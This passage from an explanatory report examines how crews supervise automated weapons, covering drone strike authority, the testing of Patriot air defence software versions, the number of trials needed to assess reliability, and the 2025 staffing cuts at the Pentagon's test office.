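| Whether to attack, wait or go home | Sergeant | During the mission |
| Whether to stop an attack | Any of the three | Until the drone releases its weapon |

The commander sets the limits that depend on information from headquarters, such as the route of the friendly patrol. The 30-minute limit means that nobody has to send a recall message that might not arrive. The team makes the decisions that depend on what the camera shows. It may narrow the commander's limits, for example by avoiding a road that turns out to be full of refugees, but it may not widen them. The time limit won't help if the patrol comes early, so the team must also be able to recognise friendly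 vehicles.

If a check takes 40 seconds and the link fails at random, a failure will interrupt about one check in eight. The team should then restart the check, because a vehicle moving at 36 kilometres an hour can travel 750 metres in 75 seconds, and the vehicle that reappears may be a different one. If the drone needs 20 seconds between the order and the release, the link will drop in about 6% of attacks. The drone must then break off, because a stop command could no longer reach it. Enemy jamming could make both figures much higher.

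If the drone is allowed to attack by itself when the link is down, the team cannot stop wrong attacks during that time. Suppose eight civilian trucks use the area during each mission, the software marks 2% of them as armoured vehicles, and the team stops half of the wrong attacks it can see. The table gives the expected number of trucks attacked in 100 missions, assuming the drone carries enough weapons to attack everything it marks.

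| Rule | Original area, 8 trucks per mission | Smaller area, 1 truck per mission |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision at all | 16 | 2 |
| Team supervises, and the drone attacks alone when the link is down | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| Team supervises, and the drone holds fire when the link is down | 6.4 | 0.8 |

In this example, choosing a quieter area prevents more errors than adding the team does. The team still more than halves the remaining errors, provided the drone holds fire when the link is down. But the smaller area may also exclude some enemy vehicles, and the commander has to decide before launch how many to leave unattacked.

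## Testing the system with ordinary crews

Choices about displays, training and authority all depend on guesses about how crews will behave. A test can replace those guesses with measurements, but only if the crew could fail it. The programme should therefore write down beforehand which results would mean that oversight is not working. These might include crews catching fewer than half of the machine's errors in time, or making more mistakes supervising the machine than the machine makes alone.

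### A test that a crew could fail

Testers should choose crews at random from ordinary units, so that their aptitude and training match the target audience description. Before the 2012 test of a Patriot software version called PDB-7, the Army transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E (the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), found that this left the unit with many inexperienced users and large differences in skill. Such a unit may be weaker than most, so it is not necessarily a good test of junior operators. DOT&E asked the Army to use test units with a representative mix of skill.

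Hawley worries instead that if poorly trained crews do badly, nobody can tell whether the system or the training was at fault. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, calls this a "hollow test", because it meets the requirement to hold a test but gives the programme little useful information. Hawley wants testers to confirm that crews are competent before they start. But if ordinary units don't reach that standard, the results won't show how well the system works with the crews the Army actually has.

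Using two groups solves most of this problem. One group would get the training that units receive now, and the other would train until it met Hawley's standard. If both groups miss the same errors, the display or the task is probably at fault. If only the group with ordinary training misses them, the Army has to improve everyone's training or give crews an easier job.

The crews also shouldn't know in advance what will happen in a test. In the 2009–10 test of the PDB-6.5 software, they knew that a simulated cyberattack was planned, and DOT&E concluded that this biased the data on their responses. DOT&E later asked for unannounced target launches within long windows, so that operators would have to watch for a target instead of waiting for a scheduled one.

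Testers can take realistic faults from earlier engineering tests. In 2015, PDB-8 sometimes failed to classify targets properly, chose the wrong type of interceptor or sent too many IFF queries, according to DOT&E. The Army changed the software to correct the IFF problem, but testers could still reproduce it in a simulator to see whether a crew would notice.

To measure fatigue, testers could show some crews a wrong label in the first hour of a 12-hour shift and others the same label in the eleventh. Most shifts should contain no planted error, because soldiers will otherwise learn to expect one. The PDB-6.5 test had no phase of sustained operations, which DOT&E accepted because the software had changed less than planned. That is a fair reason not to measure the equipment's reliability again, but the test also lost the phase most likely to show crews getting tired.

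Testers should run the same recorded tracks with the machine alone, with a crew that can't see the machine's labels, and with a crew supervising the machine. The table gives an invented result for 1,000 tracks.

| Arrangement | Machine errors left uncorrected | Errors added by the crew | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 40 | None | 40 |
| Crew alone | None | 150 | 150 |
| Crew supervising the machine | 24 | 30 | 54 |

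The crew corrected 16 wrong labels but reversed 30 right ones, so it did worse than the break-even rule allows. Supervision might still be worth having if the 16 were friendly aircraft and the 30 were cheap drones. Without the machine-alone runs, supervision would look like a success, because the crew makes far fewer mistakes with the machine than without it. The crew-alone runs show whether operators can judge a track themselves. Testers would have to leave out these runs for ballistic missiles, which are too fast for manual control.

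### What to measure

| Measure | How to get it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors caught | Count the planted errors that the crew corrects before the deadline | Giving credit for errors noticed too late |
| Wrongful overrides | Count the correct outputs that the crew reverses or delays past the deadline | Including too few correct outputs |
| Time to intervene | Time the crew from the first visible sign of an error to the command that stops the shot | Averaging only the crews that intervened |
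| Knowledge of the mode | Pause the simulator and ask what the system will do next if nobody acts | Accepting the name of the mode as an answer |
| Knowledge of sensor health | In the same pause, ask which sensors and links are failing | Asking so often that crews prepare for the question |

An average stopping time can easily hide failures. If six crews in ten stop a wrong shot after nine seconds on average and the other four never stop it, the average is well within a 15-second window, but 40% of the crews have failed. The question about the mode should also cover what a command will do, because the word "automatic" alone might not have reminded Patriot's tactical director in 2003 what his order would do.

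Questionnaires can't replace these measures, because an operator who accepts a wrong label usually doesn't know it is wrong. The crews who celebrated in 2003 didn't know they had hit an F/A-18, and they would probably have praised the system in a questionnaire that night.

Operators can still report what they noticed, such as a heavy workload or a confusing label. Their answers are more useful when testers compare them with the simulator's log. If a crew remembers two wrong labels and the log contains ten, the crew probably missed or forgot the other eight.

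### The 2006 test of Patriot's PDB-6 software

The Army wrote PDB-6 to correct many of the faults that had contributed to the 2003 shootdowns. Its operational test also included the new fire coordination center. Hawley's team evaluated the human side of the test.

The test unit trained from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006. Hawley and Mares report that it completed its training events but did not meet its performance goals. Hawley's 2007 report lists several reasons. The training focused on completing events rather than on how well the soldiers performed, and it neglected air battles, the unit's main task in the test. The standards were too low, the teaching methods were unsuitable, and soldiers got poor feedback after exercises.

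The test ran from the summer of 2006 to early 2007, according to DOT&E's summary in *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*. In three flight tests that autumn, Patriot intercepted two ballistic missile targets and a cruise missile target. The Army had only one simulator that could feed artificial targets into real Patriot equipment, so it could test only one battery at a time. It therefore couldn't properly recreate the night of the F/A-18 shootdown, when several batteries seemed to be tracking the same false missile.

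Fratricides like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. Hawley gives no count and DOT&E's public summary does not mention fratricides, so the rate cannot be compared with the two in 11 engagements of 2003.

The test planners often rewrote events to work around the crews' weaknesses. This can keep a test on schedule, but it removes the difficult situations the test most needs. Hawley also found that testers were mainly interested in hardware and software, and treated the operators' effect on performance as a secondary matter that questionnaires could mostly cover. The Army's rules encouraged this by classifying soldier performance as a "supportability" issue, separate from system performance.

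The Army Evaluation Center nevertheless concluded that PDB-6 required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. DOT&E reached the same conclusion about "some Patriot operations" and added that the software had increased some operators' workload. Hawley inferred that Patriot had become too complex for its operators to use effectively without better training. DOT&E's narrower wording leaves open the possibility that crews could handle the more routine operations.

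The successful intercepts showed that Patriot could hit a target, but the crew's hardest job is to recognise when the system has chosen the wrong one. Before 2003, the Army assumed that operators would make up for Patriot's known classification errors, but nobody had tested whether they could.

Hawley's team then came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of the software, with a promise that someone would fix the problems later. There was a case for releasing it, since DOT&E found that Patriot now worked much better with other air defence systems than in 2002, and holding back PDB-6 would have left the same crews with older software.

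But the Army had no reliable way to enforce the promise. Before release, a programme manager had to produce a plan for repairing equipment, which the Army's independent evaluator could monitor. The evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training. The Army could close this gap by also requiring a training plan and a retest of the crews before release.

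DOT&E's findings on the next three versions suggest that the training problem persisted.

| Software | Test dates | DOT&E's finding about crews |
|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | 2006–07 | Some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard |
| PDB-6.5 | 2009–10 | The system's complexity exceeded operators' capabilities and training |
| PDB-7 | 2012–13 | Training was inadequate for complex engagements |
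| PDB-8 | 2016–17 | Training was still inadequate for complex engagements |

Patriot successfully engaged all five flight-test targets in the PDB-8 test. By then, according to DOT&E, the Army had satisfactorily addressed 15 of 25 earlier recommendations, but those on training, representative crews and unannounced launches were still open. In 2018, DOT&E reported that PDB-8 was at least as good as PDB-7 overall but had new problems in human systems integration. The test data supported the decision to field PDB-8.

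That decision is defensible for the same reason as the release of PDB-6. But if each version only has to be as good as the last, the Army can keep improving Patriot without ever showing that an ordinary crew can supervise it.

### How many trials are enough

Five successes out of five sound impressive but prove little about reliability. If a system or crew fails in a share *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is:

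(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, testers need 59 trials without a failure. A crew with a 5% failure rate would have a 4.8% chance of completing that many without failing (0.95⁵⁹), compared with 5.1% for 58 trials. To claim a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence, testers need 299 trials without a failure.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
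|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,700 |

To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, testers need about 3 divided by that rate in consecutive trials without a failure. By the exact formula, five successes in five trials rule out only failure rates above 45%.

Demanding a perfect score can also be unfair to a good crew. A crew that fails 1% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a mistake. Testers who can run more trials should therefore set a pass mark in advance that allows a few failures.

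Showing that oversight is not working takes far fewer trials than showing that it is. Suppose a programme claims that its crews catch 80% of the machine's errors, but in a test they catch only four errors out of ten. If the claim were true, a result that bad would happen less than 1% of the time. So even a small test is worth running, although a good result would not prove much.

It is hard to run enough independent trials because a crew that has just missed a false track will look harder for the next one, so each surprise may need a new crew. There were about 60 Patriot fire units in the 2003 war. With three crews each and one surprise per crew, they would provide 180 trials, enough to support a claim about a 5% failure rate but not a 1% rate.

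Rare errors also take a long time to appear. If a machine mislabels one track in 1,000 and a crew sees one track a minute, 59 errors will take about 983 hours to appear, or 82 shifts of 12 hours. Planting extra errors shortens the test, but some trials must still run on long, quiet watches, because the catch rate for rare errors is what matters on deployment.

Software updates make this harder, because a new version may fail in new ways. The four Patriot versions entered operational testing three or four years apart, which left time for a large test of each. Drone software can change during a single operation. If a new version arrived every month, testers would have to run about ten trials a day to complete 299 on each version.

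A programme can save work by first running each new version on the same recorded tracks without a crew. Testers can then concentrate on the tracks whose labels have changed and a sample of the others. Units could also run their own trials. If 50 crews each faced one planted error a month in a simulator and half caught it, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 36% and 64%. That range is far too wide to certify a failure rate below 1%, but the trials would reveal a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 50% after an update.

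### The Pentagon's test office after the 2025 cuts

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 as an independent check on weapons testing. The services run the tests. DOT&E approves the test plans for programmes on its oversight list, assesses the results and reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. DefenseScoop reports that his order limited the office to 30 civilian posts and 15 military personnel. He said this would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

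Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. A defense official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, which would fit the official's count if seven were vacant. Senator Warren's office (2026) cites the same audit for an earlier figure of 126, but that number doesn't match GAO's table.

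GAO's table shows 30 civilian posts in June 2025 and 45, about half the original number, in January 2026. The land warfare team recovered least, going from 19 posts to four and then five. The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. There were about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026. These ratios exclude military staff and the contractors whose support Hegseth's order ended.

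The reorganisation streamlined some processes, but GAO found that it reduced DOT&E's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. They also lost normal access to test data for about two months. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. In June 2026 the office was still analysing its workload.

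New weapons can also reach soldiers with little attention from DOT&E. As of February 2026, its list included only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). DOT&E staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests.

More staff would improve the chance that someone notices a mismatch between a weapon and its crew, but would not guarantee that it gets fixed. In 2017, long before the cuts, DOT&E was still asking for representative Patriot crews and unannounced launches, at least four years after it first requested them.

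An earlier GAO review had recommended changes suited to frequently updated software, including repeated testing and continuing input from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations. By August 2026, according to Senator Warren's office, it had not addressed any of them.

There is little recent public evidence on crews. The Army planned more operational testing in fiscal year 2026 for LTAMDS, a new radar that works with Patriot missiles and the Integrated Battle Command System. DOT&E planned to issue a classified report on its findings before the radar went to Guam. For AI targeting aids such as Maven, there seem to be no public operational test results that measure how well ordinary soldiers catch errors.

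Older evidence has also become harder to find. DOT&E issued its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, but on 30 July the Pentagon restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. *Пентагон удалил рассекреченные данные о военных испытаниях за 25 лет* (Теляшев, 2026), a Russian state media article based on Bloomberg's reporting, says the Pentagon feared that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has posted copies in *POGO Preserves Hidden DOT&E Operational Testing Documents*.

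The fear is reasonable, since an enemy would like to know which tracks confuse a Patriot crew. But the Pentagon could withhold those details and still publish whether crews of normal skill passed. DOT&E's public reports on Patriot did roughly this. They said the training was inadequate and left the specific shortfalls to classified versions.
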